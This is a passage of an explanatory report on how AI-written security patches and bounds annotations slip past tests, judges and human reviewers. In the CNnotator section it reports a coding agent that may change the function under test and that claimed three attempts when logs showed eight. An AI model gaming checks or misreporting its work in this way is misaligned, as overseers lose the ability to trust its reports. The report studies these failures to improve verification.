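Some of the grading errors made the models look better. The reference fix for the Linux flaw Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error, a limit that is wrong by one. The kernel's maintainers corrected it in the next commit. Of 783 patches for this flaw, 248 reproduced the error, and the graders caught 24. If none of the other 224 were already counted as adding a vulnerability, including them would raise the share of all patches that add one from 4.5% to about 8%.

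The graders also missed errors in the Chrome patches. Between 38.5% and 41.9% of the patches with the correct overall design moved the memory error into a callback, a function that runs later, and the graders marked many of these as clean. The August paper's clean-fix rate is therefore probably too high for these two vulnerabilities.

flyingpenguin is also right that the study has no human baseline. The kernel maintainers' own first fix contained the off-by-one error, so people working on these vulnerabilities make mistakes too. The study can show that these patches needed more checking, but not that the models did worse than developers would have.

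Anthropic, whose model was one of the two in the study, told 1Password that patch generation has outpaced verification. It recommended verifying patches by running the code instead of only inspecting it, with experts as the final reviewers for now. This would catch many patches that merely look right, but the choice of what to run matters because, as noze points out, rerunning the original exploit gives the same result for a fragile patch as for a solid one.

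### Functional tests as the acceptance check

Most projects run a functional test suite, which checks that the program still works. In Al-Maamari's study, 29% of the vulnerability patches that passed such a suite remained exploitable.

The patches came from a single prompt that named the type of weakness and asked for the complete corrected code. The model had no exploit to run and only one attempt. The model was probably Gemini 3 Flash, based on the paper's method section and references.

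The results behind the average varied widely by type of weakness. Of 20 patches for permission flaws, three were fully correct and seven passed the functional tests but remained exploitable. A team relying on those tests would have accepted ten patches and been falsely assured by seven of them (70%). The 20 patches probably cover only four vulnerabilities, at five attempts each, so the 70% illustrates the problem more than it estimates how common it is.

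None of the 40 input validation patches fixed the vulnerability, although 95% compiled. Al-Maamari suggests that the model lacked information about what counts as valid input in each application. A general instruction to validate the input does not provide that information.

The 29% may also be too low. The study counted a patch as secure if it stopped a prepared exploit, so some patches it scored as fully correct may block only the route that exploit took. Finding those patches would require attacks that the study did not run.

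Al-Maamari also concludes that security patching is an "all-or-nothing" capability, because almost no patches came close to a perfect score without reaching it. That result is largely due to the scoring method, which awards half of the score only if the patch stops the exploit. A patch that closes three of four routes therefore gets the same security score as one that closes none, if the exploit uses the route left open. The result does not show that partial protection is rare, or that another attempt would not help. In the *P2Patch* study, single-pass patches blocked most of the attack paths that the researchers had held back.

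### Silent failures in coding agents

Bai and colleagues looked for patches that passed functional checks but still contained a security fault. They ran seven agent frameworks, all using the older model GPT-4o mini, on 150 Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code. In others, it had to repair a known vulnerability in a real project. The experiment produced 1,030 valid runs.

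The team then used the scanner Bandit and a risk score to screen the patches that had passed. The score rises when user input and a dangerous operation appear in the same patch. These tools flagged 252 candidates, of which manual review confirmed 170. The other 82, almost a third, were false alarms. The 170 include 39 partial cases, in which the agent attempted a relevant defence but left a plausible way around it.

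The paper omits the number of runs that passed the functional checks, but that number cannot exceed 1,030, so the false-assurance rate in this sample was at least 16.5%. The true rate could be higher because nobody manually reviewed the patches that the screening tools had not flagged. The sample rate is also a poor guide to the rate in typical projects, since the researchers selected some tasks specifically to find more examples of rare failures.

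Weak repairs like those described above made up 46% of the confirmed failures. In 42 cases the agent kept the dangerous call, often while adding a length check or renaming variables, and in another 36 it added a defence that an attacker could bypass. Another 22 failures lacked a required defence altogether, mostly in real projects where the agent had to infer what to add because the existing code had no example to copy. This supports Rashidi's argument that missing checks are harder to supply than library replacements.

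Bai and colleagues suggest that incomplete defences may be especially dangerous because they look like protection. Their risk scores only weakly support this. Incomplete defences averaged 17.7, versus 16.7 for dangerous calls left in place, and the scores come from matching text patterns rather than attempting attacks. The suggestion is still reasonable, since a reviewer who sees a new check may assume that it works.

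One researcher decided most cases after a single review of each, which leaves room for judgement. A second researcher independently classified 35 cases, and agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Ten of the 170 confirmed cases depended on how someone later deployed the code or on an unclear repair request, so calling them failures is debatable.

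### Checking what else the patch changed

Blocking an attack is easy if the patch also blocks legitimate use. In the OpenSC example, Sarker and Lahiri compare the developers' fix with a faulty patch that rejects every name the program can translate. The faulty patch stops the exploit because it rejects the name the exploit uses. It also builds and passes the project's tests, none of which checks that a valid name still creates a file.

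DeepDiff uses the original vulnerable program as the reference, so developers don't have to write the expected results in advance. It runs the original and patched versions on inputs that did not crash the original, and compares the values that the affected function writes to memory. If the original program created a file for a valid name and the patched version does not, DeepDiff reports the name as evidence of a behaviour change.

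Sarker and Lahiri studied 385 patches for memory errors in C and C++ projects. All of them stopped the original crash, but 251 were wrong. The researchers created the wrong ones by altering developers' patches, for example by reversing a condition, so the results may not apply to the mistakes that models make.

| Method | Wrong patches detected | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Run the patched program and look for crashes or build failures | 6% | Not given |
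| Compare both versions, with inputs based on altered exploits | 10% | 6% |
| Compare both versions, with inputs written by a model for that patch | 64% | 18% |
| Have a model compare the code without running it | 79% | 19% |

Comparing the two versions raised detection of wrong patches from 6% to 64% on the same inputs. The choice of inputs mattered almost as much, since comparisons that used altered exploits as inputs found only 10% of the wrong patches. The researchers got better inputs by having Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and propose ones that should expose a change in behaviour.

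The last method detected the most wrong patches, but its predictions are untested. When the researchers turned these predictions into inputs and ran the ones that did not crash the original program, about 65% showed a real difference in behaviour. A difference found by running the code is more useful in practice than a model's explanation because it gives a reviewer a concrete input to examine.

Accepting every patch that DeepDiff does not flag would be unsafe. In this collection, 65% of the patches that stopped the crash were wrong. Among those that the 64% method let through, about 45% were still wrong, compared with about 33% for the 79% method. These shares depend on how many wrong patches the researchers put into the collection, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for predicting results elsewhere.

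Some flagged patches were correct because developers meant to change how the program handled inputs that had not crashed it. For example, one OpenSC fix also made the program stop after an error it had previously ignored. Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to technical limits of their comparison. Requiring stronger evidence of an observable change reduced the false alarm rate from 18% to 13%, while the detection rate fell only from 64% to 62%.

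DeepDiff is better suited to fixes that change behaviour (the second row of the 1Password table) than to fragile fixes. A guard against one exploit may not affect any ordinary input, so a comparison of ordinary behaviour would find nothing wrong. In the search example, doubling the quotes has no effect on field names without quotes. Switching to the restricted evaluator is the safer repair, but it could break a legitimate filter that calls a Java method, and the comparison would then flag it. Detecting the unguarded `minimum` requires a new attack that uses it.

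## Bounds annotations that compile but state the wrong size

The OpenSC developers fixed their flaw by hand, adding an upper-limit check before one array access. With a bounds annotation, the developer or model only has to state the size, and the compiler adds a check at every access through the pointer. If the stated size is too large, the program can still compile, pass its tests and contain all the expected checks, yet let an attacker reach memory beyond the array.

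### How a declared size becomes a check

A pointer in C holds just an address. To read `p[i]`, a program multiplies `i` by the size of one element, adds the result to the address in `p`, and reads whatever is there. The pointer doesn't record how many elements there are, so `p[500]` compiles even if the array has only 16. An attacker who can influence `i` may be able to read secrets or overwrite other data.

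If the code states that `p` has *n* elements, the compiler can test the index first:

0 ≤ *i* < *n*

When the test fails, the program stops before it touches the memory. Programmers call this a trap.

Checked C, a dialect of C from Microsoft Research, gives array pointers their own type, with a size such as `count(n)` or a range such as `bounds(lo, hi)`. The `-fbounds-safety` extension to the C compiler Clang adds annotations to ordinary pointers instead. `__counted_by(n)` means *n* elements, and `__sized_by(n)` means *n* bytes.

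Many pointers need no annotation under the Clang extension, according to its design document, *-fbounds-safety*. A local pointer automatically becomes a "wide pointer", which carries the limits of its memory along with the address. Pointers in function parameters and structure fields must keep their normal size because separately compiled code relies on it. Unless an annotation gives a size, the compiler treats these pointers as pointing to a single object and rejects code that uses them as arrays.

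A model often adds the annotation to fix that compile error, but as with a scanner warning, a wrong size can clear the error as well as the true one. Sometimes an annotation can't express the true size. *RFC*, the proposal for the extension on the forum of LLVM (the project that develops Clang), rules out a count stored in a nested structure or in an element of another array. The model then has to rearrange the code or find another expression that compiles.

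### What the compiler can verify and what it has to trust

Suppose a function declares a parameter as `__counted_by(n)`, and a caller passes it a local pointer to 16 elements with `n` set to 64. If the caller's file and the function's file both use `-fbounds-safety`, the local pointer is a wide pointer, which also stores where the memory really ends. The compiler inserts a check that compares the two sizes at the call, and the program traps there. It inserts a similar check where code stores a pointer and its count in a structure. It also reports an error if two declarations of the same function have different annotations.

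These comparisons need a reliable starting point. Memory from `malloc` has one, because the function's annotated declaration ties the result to the number of bytes requested.

A pointer from a file compiled without the flag has no such starting point. The calling file contains no inserted checks, so the receiving function relies on whatever size the caller passes. The compiler's optimiser also assumes that adding this size to the address can't overflow, and may simplify or remove checks on that basis.

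A pointer from an unannotated library is also unverified. The compiler marks pointers from system headers as `__unsafe_indexable` by default and won't convert them to checked pointers. A developer can force the conversion with `__unsafe_forge_bidi_indexable`, which takes a size in bytes that the compiler cannot verify. Both cases are trusted boundaries, where every later check depends on an unverified size.

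### A 64-byte buffer declared as 64 integers

An invented example shows what a wrong size does at such a boundary. A function stores a value in a table of four-byte integers, and a model annotates the table with the only size available:

```
void set_entry(int32_t *__counted_by(size) table, size_t size,
               size_t i, int32_t value) {
    table[i] = value;    // inserted check: if (i >= size) trap();
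}
```

An older file, compiled without the flag, calls the function:

```
int32_t table[16];
set_entry(table, sizeof table, i, value);
```

In C, `sizeof table` gives the size in bytes. The table has 16 four-byte elements, so the result is 64, but the annotation uses that number as the element count. The checks therefore permit access to 64 × 4 = 256 bytes, 192 of them past the end of the table. A write to index 63 passes the check and lands on the last four of those bytes.

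The correct annotation counts bytes:

```
int32_t *__sized_by(size) table
```

Entry `i` now has to fit within 64 bytes, which makes 15 the highest permitted index.

Ordinary tests use indexes 0 to 15 and pass with either annotation when the caller is the older file. Exposing the error takes a pair of tests, one on each side of the limit:

| Annotation | Calling file | Index 15 | Index 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
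| `__sized_by(size)`, correct | With or without the flag | Works | Traps |
| `__counted_by(size)`, wrong | Without the flag | Works | Writes past the end |
| `__counted_by(size)`, wrong | With the flag | Fails at the call | Fails at the call |

Testing only index 16 could mislead. If the test file is compiled with the flag, the wrong annotation produces the expected trap, but only because the call itself fails. Testing index 15 as well reveals the problem.

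A write past the end can also crash the program for reasons other than a failed bounds check, so the test should confirm that the check caused the crash. LLVM's *Implementation plans for -fbounds-safety* describes how Clang labels bounds-check traps in debugging information, with names that include "Bounds check failed".

### Wrong sizes in the Linux kernel

An annotation that states too small a size blocks valid memory accesses, though the first test may not reveal it. *Enabling Memory Safety of C Programs using LLMs* (Mohammed, Lal and colleagues, 2024) describes a function in the file server vsftpd that converts line endings. The function can turn one character into two, so the output buffer needs room for twice the input. If an annotation gave the output the same size as the input, the function would work for a file without line breaks but trap when conversion made the text longer.

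Linux kernel developers have made several documented mistakes with a related annotation, also named `__counted_by`. It identifies the field that holds the length of a variable-length array at the end of a structure. People wrote these annotations, sometimes with a pattern-matching tool called Coccinelle, so we can't use their mistakes to estimate how often language models go wrong, but they do show which errors to look for.

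Deucher (2026), in *drm/radeon*, disabled one of these annotations in a driver for AMD graphics chips. The array holds clock settings as raw bytes, and each setting occupies several bytes, with the exact number depending on the chip. The annotation gave the array's size as the number of settings instead of the number of bytes. With ten settings of eight bytes each, it would have permitted access to only ten of the 80 bytes. The invented example has the same confusion of units, but in the opposite direction.

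Another annotation in that driver came from a change that Deucher titled "silence UBSAN warning", referring to the kernel's run-time checker. Wendling later commented out the annotation because a newer version of Clang rejected it. Each element of the annotated array can vary in length, so the number of elements doesn't determine how much memory the array occupies.

A program can also set the correct count too late. The Linux kernel's *clk* commit annotated an array of hardware clocks and moved the assignment of its count earlier, because the count must be set before the array is used. The Raspberry Pi clock driver still filled the array first. According to the security company Mondoo's entry for CVE-2024-39461, the checker therefore treated the array as having zero elements and reported valid accesses as errors. The fix set the count first and kept the annotation.

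Deucher fixed the same problem differently in AMD's power-management code, where drivers set the count only after filling the arrays. The change removed 13 annotations, which stopped the false warnings but also ended the bounds checks on those arrays.

The Linux kernel's *drm* patch series had received approvals, and a maintainer had applied it, when another developer wrote "STOP!". The graphics firmware sometimes stores the count used as the limit in a different byte order from the one the processor expects. A four-byte count of 16 would then read as 268,435,456, and a bounds check using that limit would catch almost no out-of-bounds accesses.

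The kernel's history probably under-represents counts that are too large, because those cause no complaint.

To prevent the timing errors, `-fbounds-safety` requires code that changes a pointer or its count to assign both side by side. The compiler also inserts a check that the new memory is large enough for the new count.

A bounds annotation can state the wrong size after a program resizes a buffer. If the program grows an array from 16 elements to 32 but keeps the old count, it can't use the upper half. If it shrinks the array from 32 elements to 16 and keeps the old count, the checks allow access to 16 elements past the end. Assigning the pointer and count together prevents both mistakes if the new count is right, but the compiler can't enforce this in a file built without the flag.

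### Conversions, coverage and disabled builds

A model can also clear a compile error by taking a pointer out of the checking system. The forced conversion described above does this with a size that the model supplies. The extension also has a one-line setting, `__ptrcheck_abi_assume_unsafe_indexable()`, that makes pointers in function parameters, structure fields and global variables behave like plain C pointers, with no checks, unless they have their own annotation. The setting works much like a scanner's skip comment but covers many pointers at once.

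Some unsafe conversions are justified. When Mohammed and colleagues ported vsftpd to Checked C, they found code that read the second character of a string only after checking that the first was a hyphen. The read was safe because the hyphen showed that the string didn't end at the first character, but the compiler couldn't prove this, so the researchers added a conversion that bypassed its check. A reviewer needs to see a reason like this for each conversion. In Clang, these conversions have `unsafe` in their names, so an acceptance check can easily count them before and after an edit.

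Partial coverage is normal during adoption. LLVM's *Adoption Guide for -fbounds-safety* recommends enabling the flag for one C file at a time, annotating that file and running the tests before moving to the next. Files that don't have the flag enabled yet have no inserted checks. The extension doesn't support C++, so C++ files in a mixed project aren't covered.

Annotations in the source may also have no effect on the compiled program. Clang supplies a header that replaces them with nothing when the flag that enables them is off. This lets other compilers build the same code, but a reviewer can't tell from the annotations whether the compiled program contains any checks. In March 2026, LLVM's guide still directed users to a preview in a separate copy of the compiler because the main version did not yet offer the feature.

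In the kernel, too, annotations in the source lead to run-time checks only if the build turns on `CONFIG_UBSAN_BOUNDS`, for array indexes, or `CONFIG_FORTIFY_SOURCE`, for functions that copy memory and text. According to its message, the *clk* commit was preparation for compiler support that was still to come.

In XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems, developers can choose whether a failed bounds check halts the system or only reports an event, according to the build document *bound checks*. The reporting mode helps developers find wrong annotations without crashing machines, but like SELinux's permissive mode, it blocks nothing. As with a sandbox, the dependable way to test the protection is to violate it deliberately, in this case by triggering an overflow in a program compiled with its release settings.

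### How the Checked C study divided the task

Mohammed and colleagues built MSA, a tool that used GPT-4 to convert C programs to Checked C. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the study is still the most detailed account of models writing bounds annotations for real programs.

MSA starts with 3C, an analysis program that uses no language model. 3C adds only the annotations it can derive reliably, so it leaves out any size that involves arithmetic. It can also guess other sizes, but the researchers turned this feature off after nearly a third of the guesses looked wrong.

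GPT-4 then handles the remaining pointers one function at a time, starting at the bottom of the call chain. The prompt for each function includes the annotated declarations of the functions it calls. If a called function requires a buffer of `n * 2` characters, the model can use that to annotate the caller. MSA requests ten answers to each query and takes a majority vote.

For each pointer, the prompt gives the model four choices. The model can state a size, but only if it is "completely sure", or answer "unknown" with an explanation. It can also mark the pointer as a null-terminated string or add a size parameter that callers must supply. Mohammed and colleagues included "unknown" to reduce invented answers. A developer can also see that a missing annotation still needs work, but may mistake a wrong one for finished work.

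Because the model works on functions separately, it may propose different sizes for a structure field that two functions share. MSA drops the conflicting annotations and adds a new field to hold the size, which the model updates wherever the program assigns the pointer. MSA prompts the model to set the pointer and the size field in the same statement, which prevents the late count updates that caused trouble in the kernel.

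Dividing programs into functions helped even when a whole program fitted into one prompt. On four small programs that needed 53 annotations, GPT-4 produced 26 when it saw each whole program at once, of which 19 were correct. MSA produced all 53, of which 46 were correct. Both approaches made seven errors, but MSA supplied more than twice as many correct annotations.

The main test used five real programs, among them vsftpd and the Lua language interpreter. 3C had left 922 pointers that still needed sizes:

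| Type of pointer | Annotations needed | Correct annotations from MSA |
|---|---|---|
| Arrays | 272 | 212 (78%) |
| Strings | 650 | 585 (90%) |
| Total | 922 | 797 (86%) |

Of the other 125, MSA annotated 80 incorrectly and left 45 unannotated. The 78% for arrays is a better guide to how well the model determined sizes than the overall 86%, because 532 of the correct annotations were `count(0)` on a string. That annotation means only that the text ends with a null character, so the model didn't have to work out a length.

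Of the 877 annotations that MSA supplied, 80 (about 9%) were wrong. This isn't a false-assurance rate, because the researchers judged most annotations by reading them, and some of the wrong ones would have failed as soon as someone compiled or ran the program. For example, one Lua function receives a pointer to the top of a stack and reads the *n* elements below it, but MSA declared *n* elements from the pointer upwards. That range excludes every element the function reads, so the first call should trap. The paper does not report how many of the 80 declared too large a size and would have passed unnoticed.

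Inside checked code, Mohammed and colleagues are right that a wrong annotation doesn't compromise safety, because the Checked C compiler verifies everything the model writes. But Checked C also lets converted code exchange pointers with unconverted code, through what *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) calls bounds-safe interfaces. The problem in the 64-byte example returns when the caller is unconverted.

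Correcting MSA's output for vsftpd was also not enough to make the program compile, and the researchers had to change another 148 lines. The finished server started and ran without a failed check, which is encouraging but covers only one program. Checked C versions of three of the five programs were already public, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training, although its results on the other two were similar.

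### Tests that allocate the memory an annotation asks for

No published study appears to have measured how often models write the wrong size in `-fbounds-safety` annotations. The closest recent work is *CNnotator* (Byrnes and Dodds, 2026), which used a different annotation language, CN, to describe which memory a C function uses.

Their tool asks a model to annotate a function, then runs the annotated function on 100 automatically generated inputs. If a test fails, the model receives the error and can try again, up to six times. The benchmark had 31 functions, mostly in files of under 50 lines. Models wrote 17 of the harder ones. OpenAI's o3 successfully annotated 30 of the 31 functions (96.8%), 28 on the first attempt. The oldest model, GPT-4o, succeeded on 71.0%, and o3-mini had the lowest score, 64.5%. All five models tested predate the current generation, and the functions lack much of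 what makes real C difficult, such as conversions between types and complex pointer arithmetic.

The test generator allocates memory to match whatever bounds annotation it reads, so its tests can't detect an annotation that overstates the length. If an annotation states twice the true length, the generator allocates twice the memory, and the function runs without an error. In the 64-byte example, it would allocate 64 integers, and the wrong annotation would pass every time. A useful test has to take the buffer size from the real caller.

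Byrnes and Dodds describe this problem as a way for the model to "cheat". They inspected all of o3's annotations and the harder ones from the other models, and found none that conflicted with how the rest of the file used the function. They consider some excess acceptable because a CN annotation places a requirement on the caller that CN can check, whereas nothing checks the caller at a trusted boundary in `-fbounds-safety`.

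They also rebuilt the tool with Claude Code, an agent that edits files directly. It performed about as well in limited tests, but they warn that such an agent may change the function under test when it can't find an annotation. In one case, the agent reported three attempts when the logs showed eight.

### CodeMender on libwebp

Google DeepMind's CodeMender agent is the best-known example of a model writing `-fbounds-safety` annotations. In October 2025, Popa and Flynn reported that it had annotated parts of libwebp, an image compression library.

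In their examples, the repair loop starts when the compiler reports an error for a pointer without enough size information, such as `bit_depths`, and the agent adds an annotation. The agent then fixes any compile errors or test failures that the annotation causes. A second model checks whether the modified function still does the same thing as the original, and if it finds a difference, the agent revises the change. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it to a project.

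The compiler finds missing and contradictory annotations, and tests that use enough of the buffer find sizes that are too small. The judge may notice that a function no longer accepts valid input. But a size that is too large at a trusted boundary can pass all three, because the program compiles and behaves the same on valid input. A judge asked about equivalent behaviour could correctly approve it.

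Asking a model judge directly whether the stated size is correct would be more useful, though the judge may repeat the first model's misreading. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a study of vulnerability patches, found that model judges agreed with the results of running the code only about 80% of the time. Popa and Flynn also list stronger tools, including fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, but they don't say which ones the agent used on its annotations.

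Popa and Flynn do not give the number of annotations, the share of libwebp they covered, the number of wrong first attempts, or the number of forced conversions. CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by then, but that total doesn't separate annotations from ordinary patches. They promised technical papers in the following months, but no accuracy figures for the annotations appear to have been published.

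Later news concerns a different use of the agent. Google released CodeMender as a managed service in July 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*). Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026) describes a process that finds a vulnerability, confirms it with a working exploit, writes a patch and submits it to a model judge. A developer has to approve the result. The article does not mention bounds annotations, which usually have no exploit to start from. The service was still in preview in November, when Google added new sandbox and approval controls (Help Net Security, 2026, *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*).

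### What "unexploitable forever" would require

In 2023, an attacker used CVE-2023-4863, a heap buffer overflow in libwebp, to break into iPhones without any action by the victim. Popa and Flynn write that the bounds annotations would have made this vulnerability, and most other buffer overflows in the annotated code, "unexploitable forever".

The claim has a sound basis because a bounds check runs immediately before the read or write. If the access falls outside the buffer's true size, the program stops, no matter which image file triggers the overflow or whether anyone has seen the attack before.

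The annotated size has to be correct. In code compiled with the flag, the compiler can trace many sizes back to an allocation, but not when an application passes libwebp a buffer and states its length. A C++ application can't use the extension, so libwebp has to rely on the length it receives. Popa and Flynn do not say whether they replayed the 2023 exploit against the annotated version.

The annotations have to cover the code where an overflow occurs, and Popa and Flynn limit their claim to the places they annotated. The build also has to enable the checks. If an application compiles its own copy of libwebp without the flag, the overflow is as exploitable as before. A developer who later adds a forced conversion could also make the overflow exploitable again without changing any of CodeMender's annotations.

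Even when all these conditions hold, an attacker may still be able to crash the application by triggering the trap, though this is far less serious than running code on someone's phone. According to the design document, the extension also does not enforce type safety, so treating an object as the wrong type can still lead to some out-of-bounds accesses. It would be more accurate to claim that the annotations block these overflows in builds that enable the checks, as long as the stated sizes remain correct.

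That is still a substantial protection. The extension's designers report that developers have adopted it in millions of lines of production C code. Its defaults also limit the mistakes a model can make, since local pointers usually get their bounds from the memory they point to, and omitting the size of an array parameter causes a compile error. In code where the extension is fully enabled, an annotation that overstates a buffer's size tends to cause a failure the first time a program calls the function.

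Partial checks can also stop real attacks. The faulty annotation in the 64-byte example blocks indexes 64 and above, whereas the original function accepted any index. An attacker could still reach the next variable in memory, but not data 1,000 bytes away. The annotation is therefore worth correcting, but probably also worth keeping until then, provided nobody counts the overflow as fixed.

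## How people and models review large numbers of security edits

The faulty edit in the 64-byte example adds a single annotation, `__counted_by(size)`. A reviewer normally reads a diff, which shows the changed lines. The annotation looks right there because the function takes a table and a size, and the annotation connects the two. It is wrong because of `sizeof table` in the calling file, which is not in the diff because the edit did not touch it.

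To approve a hardening change, a reviewer has to establish that it provides the intended protection, that it removes no other protection, and that the program still works. Tests can largely settle whether the program still works, but judging the protection usually requires information from outside the changed lines.

| Edit | What the diff contains | What the reviewer also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
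| Sandbox or access policy | The permissions granted | Which permissions the program uses, including on rare paths |
| Configuration fix | The new setting | Which other settings override it, and what the deployed system does |
| Input check | The new check | Every other route to the dangerous operation |
| Bounds annotation | The stated size | How much memory each caller allocates |

Omissions are especially hard to spot. A Rego policy that is missing its ownership condition contains no wrong line, so a reviewer can find the fault only by comparing the policy with the original requirement.

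### Automation bias and other reasons for missing a fault

Human-factors researchers describe two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output too little. People follow a machine's wrong advice, or they overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In code review, someone may approve a model's fix because the explanation sounds convincing, or may not look for excess permissions because every check passed.

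People can also rely on machines too little. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reviewer may reject a useful AI-written change even when there is enough evidence that it works.

A reviewer can miss a fault through lack of expertise, lack of time, fatigue or automation bias. Suppose a reviewer approves a seccomp filter that allows `execve`. They may not know what the call does, they may have had only two minutes to check 30 calls, or they may have been tired after reading 40 other filters. The cause is automation bias only if the same reviewer, equally rested and with the same amount of time, would have caught the call if there had been no green tick beside the change.

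Automation bias and lack of knowledge need different remedies. Hiding the check results until the reviewer has formed an opinion might reduce the bias, but it would not help someone who does not know what `execve` is.

### How volume and missed faults multiply

The number of wrong edits that get through review is

accepted wrong edits = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of edits, *e* is the share that are wrong when they reach the reviewer, and *c* is the share of wrong edits that the reviewer catches. The figures below are an illustration, not measurements.

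| Edits | Wrong on arrival | Wrong edits caught | Wrong edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50% | 25 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 80% | 50 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 50% | 125 |

The last row has 12.5 times as many accepted wrong edits as the first. Volume accounts for a factor of five and the lower catch rate for a factor of 2.5. The two are probably connected, because a team with 250 hours for review has 15 minutes for each of 1,000 edits but three minutes for each of 5,000. Volume therefore matters most in this illustration, since it adds wrong edits and may also make each one harder to catch.

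A larger set of edits also contains more sound ones, so the count alone exaggerates the damage. If reviewers reject no sound edits, the false-assurance rate after review is 1.0% in the first row (10 of 960) and 2.6% in the last (125 of 4,875). If the catch rate stays at 80%, the false-assurance rate remains 1.0% when the number of edits rises from 1,000 to 5,000. The count still matters, however, because an attacker may need only one opening.

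If 5% of 5,000 edits are wrong, reviewers would have to catch 96% of the wrong ones to keep the number accepted at ten. They could still catch only 80% if better acceptance checks cut the share of wrong edits reaching them to 1%. Improving the checks looks more realistic, because reviewers would not have to get better at catching errors while having less time. The 5% figure may be too low. In Al-Maamari's study, 29% of the vulnerability patches that passed functional tests were still exploitable. At that rate, reviewers who caught half the wrong edits in a set of 5,000 would accept 725 wrong ones.

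### What a sample can establish

A team that can't read all 5,000 edits in a batch might review a random sample. If 5% of the edits were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain at least one wrong edit about 95% of the time. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in those 60 can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the edits in the batch are wrong, provided they would recognise every fault. If they would recognise only half of the faults, that upper limit rises to about 10%.

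To show that fewer than 1% of 5,000 edits are wrong, a reviewer has to check a random sample of about 300 and find no errors. Even then, almost 50 wrong edits could remain. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare, serious faults. If five of the edits would let an attacker in, a random sample of 60 has about a 6% chance of including at least one.

Sampling works better when edits share a cause. If an agent has annotated 200 functions by the same rule and one sampled annotation confuses bytes with elements, the reviewer can send all 200 back. Reviewers are more likely to find such errors if they group edits by type and sample from each group. They can fully review the edits that grant the most dangerous permissions.

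### How maintainers handle security changes from agents

Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, found that maintainers merged AI-written security changes more slowly and less often than would be expected if reviewers were approving them with little scrutiny. They studied a public collection of 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened on popular GitHub projects, mostly in mid-2025. They identified 1,293 that concerned security by searching for keywords and checking the results by hand.

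| Agents' pull requests that maintainers had closed | Security | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| Median review time | 3.92 hours | 0.11 hours |
| Average number of review comments | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Siddiq and colleagues interpret these differences as heightened scrutiny. The extra comments support that, since a pull request that only waits in a queue doesn't attract comments. But most of the difference in merge rates comes from pull request size, which description length roughly measures. Among pull requests with descriptions of up to 69 words, maintainers merged about 86% of the security changes and 84% of the others. Security changes did worse only among those with longer descriptions, where maintainers merged 53.4% of them compared with 60.2% of the others. Three-quarters of the closed security changes were in that group.

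Merge rate and review time are poor measures of scrutiny, as a comparison with 634 security pull requests that people wrote for the same projects shows. Maintainers merged 79.2% of the human-written pull requests, a higher rate than for the agents' pull requests, which would suggest they were stricter with agents. But the human-written ones also took longer to close, with a median of 7.00 hours, which would suggest maintainers reviewed them more carefully.

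The category closest to the configuration fixes in this field had the highest merge rate, 70.1%, and the shortest median review time, 0.86 hours, compared with 9.95 hours for new security features. Configuration edits may be shorter and easier to judge, or reviewers may underestimate them. The mix of agents also explains part of the difference. Judging from the paper's percentages, OpenAI's Codex wrote more than a third of the configuration changes but only about a fifth of the features and vulnerability fixes. Maintainers typically closed Codex's security pull requests within six minutes, whatever the category, and some of them may have asked Codex for the change themselves.

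Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, came closer to measuring what review catches. They drew 675 security changes from the same collection, so their study is not independent of the first, and ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases the scanner reported a new problem. The paper breaks the results down by agent, and adding those figures up gives the following totals:

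| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new Semgrep warning |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

Maintainers merged changes with new warnings about as often as changes without them. If reviewers had been filtering out these problems, new warnings should have been much more common among rejected changes than among merged ones.

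This result is worrying, but Semgrep's warnings measure faults only loosely. Nobody confirmed that the flagged code was exploitable, and 36% of the 853 findings concerned inefficient regular expressions, text-matching patterns that can make a program slow. The count would also exclude any faults that reviewers had corrected before the merge.

The reasons for rejection also make merge rate a weaker measure of caution. Maintainers closed 38.8% of the rejected changes without explanation, and another 12.3% closed after inactivity. They rejected 10.5% for introducing bugs or breaking compatibility. None of the 14 rejection categories used by Rabbi and colleagues is specifically for security flaws.

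### What reviewers say they do

Early research on AI assistants and security focused on overconfidence. In a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues, 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Assistants from that time are now several generations old, and the participants were writing code, not reviewing it. Later studies examined code review, and the reviewers in them describe themselves as wary.

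Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each answered matched questions about human and AI authors.

| Response | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Own reasoning through critical cases is what most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
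| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pause the review if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Overall, 61.1% of respondents said they require more evidence for AI-authored changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) adds that reviewers wanted a rationale grounded in the project and validation beyond the automated tests. Both papers have the same number of respondents and countries, so the second probably reports more answers from the same people rather than independently confirming the first.

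These answers are evidence that reviewers know the risk, but weaker evidence of what they do when they are busy. Developers who volunteer for such a survey may care more about review than most, and matched questions about human and AI authors encourage people to contrast the two. Even if the answers are honest, a reviewer can be suspicious of a policy without knowing which permission is unnecessary.

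### A company that doubled its pull requests

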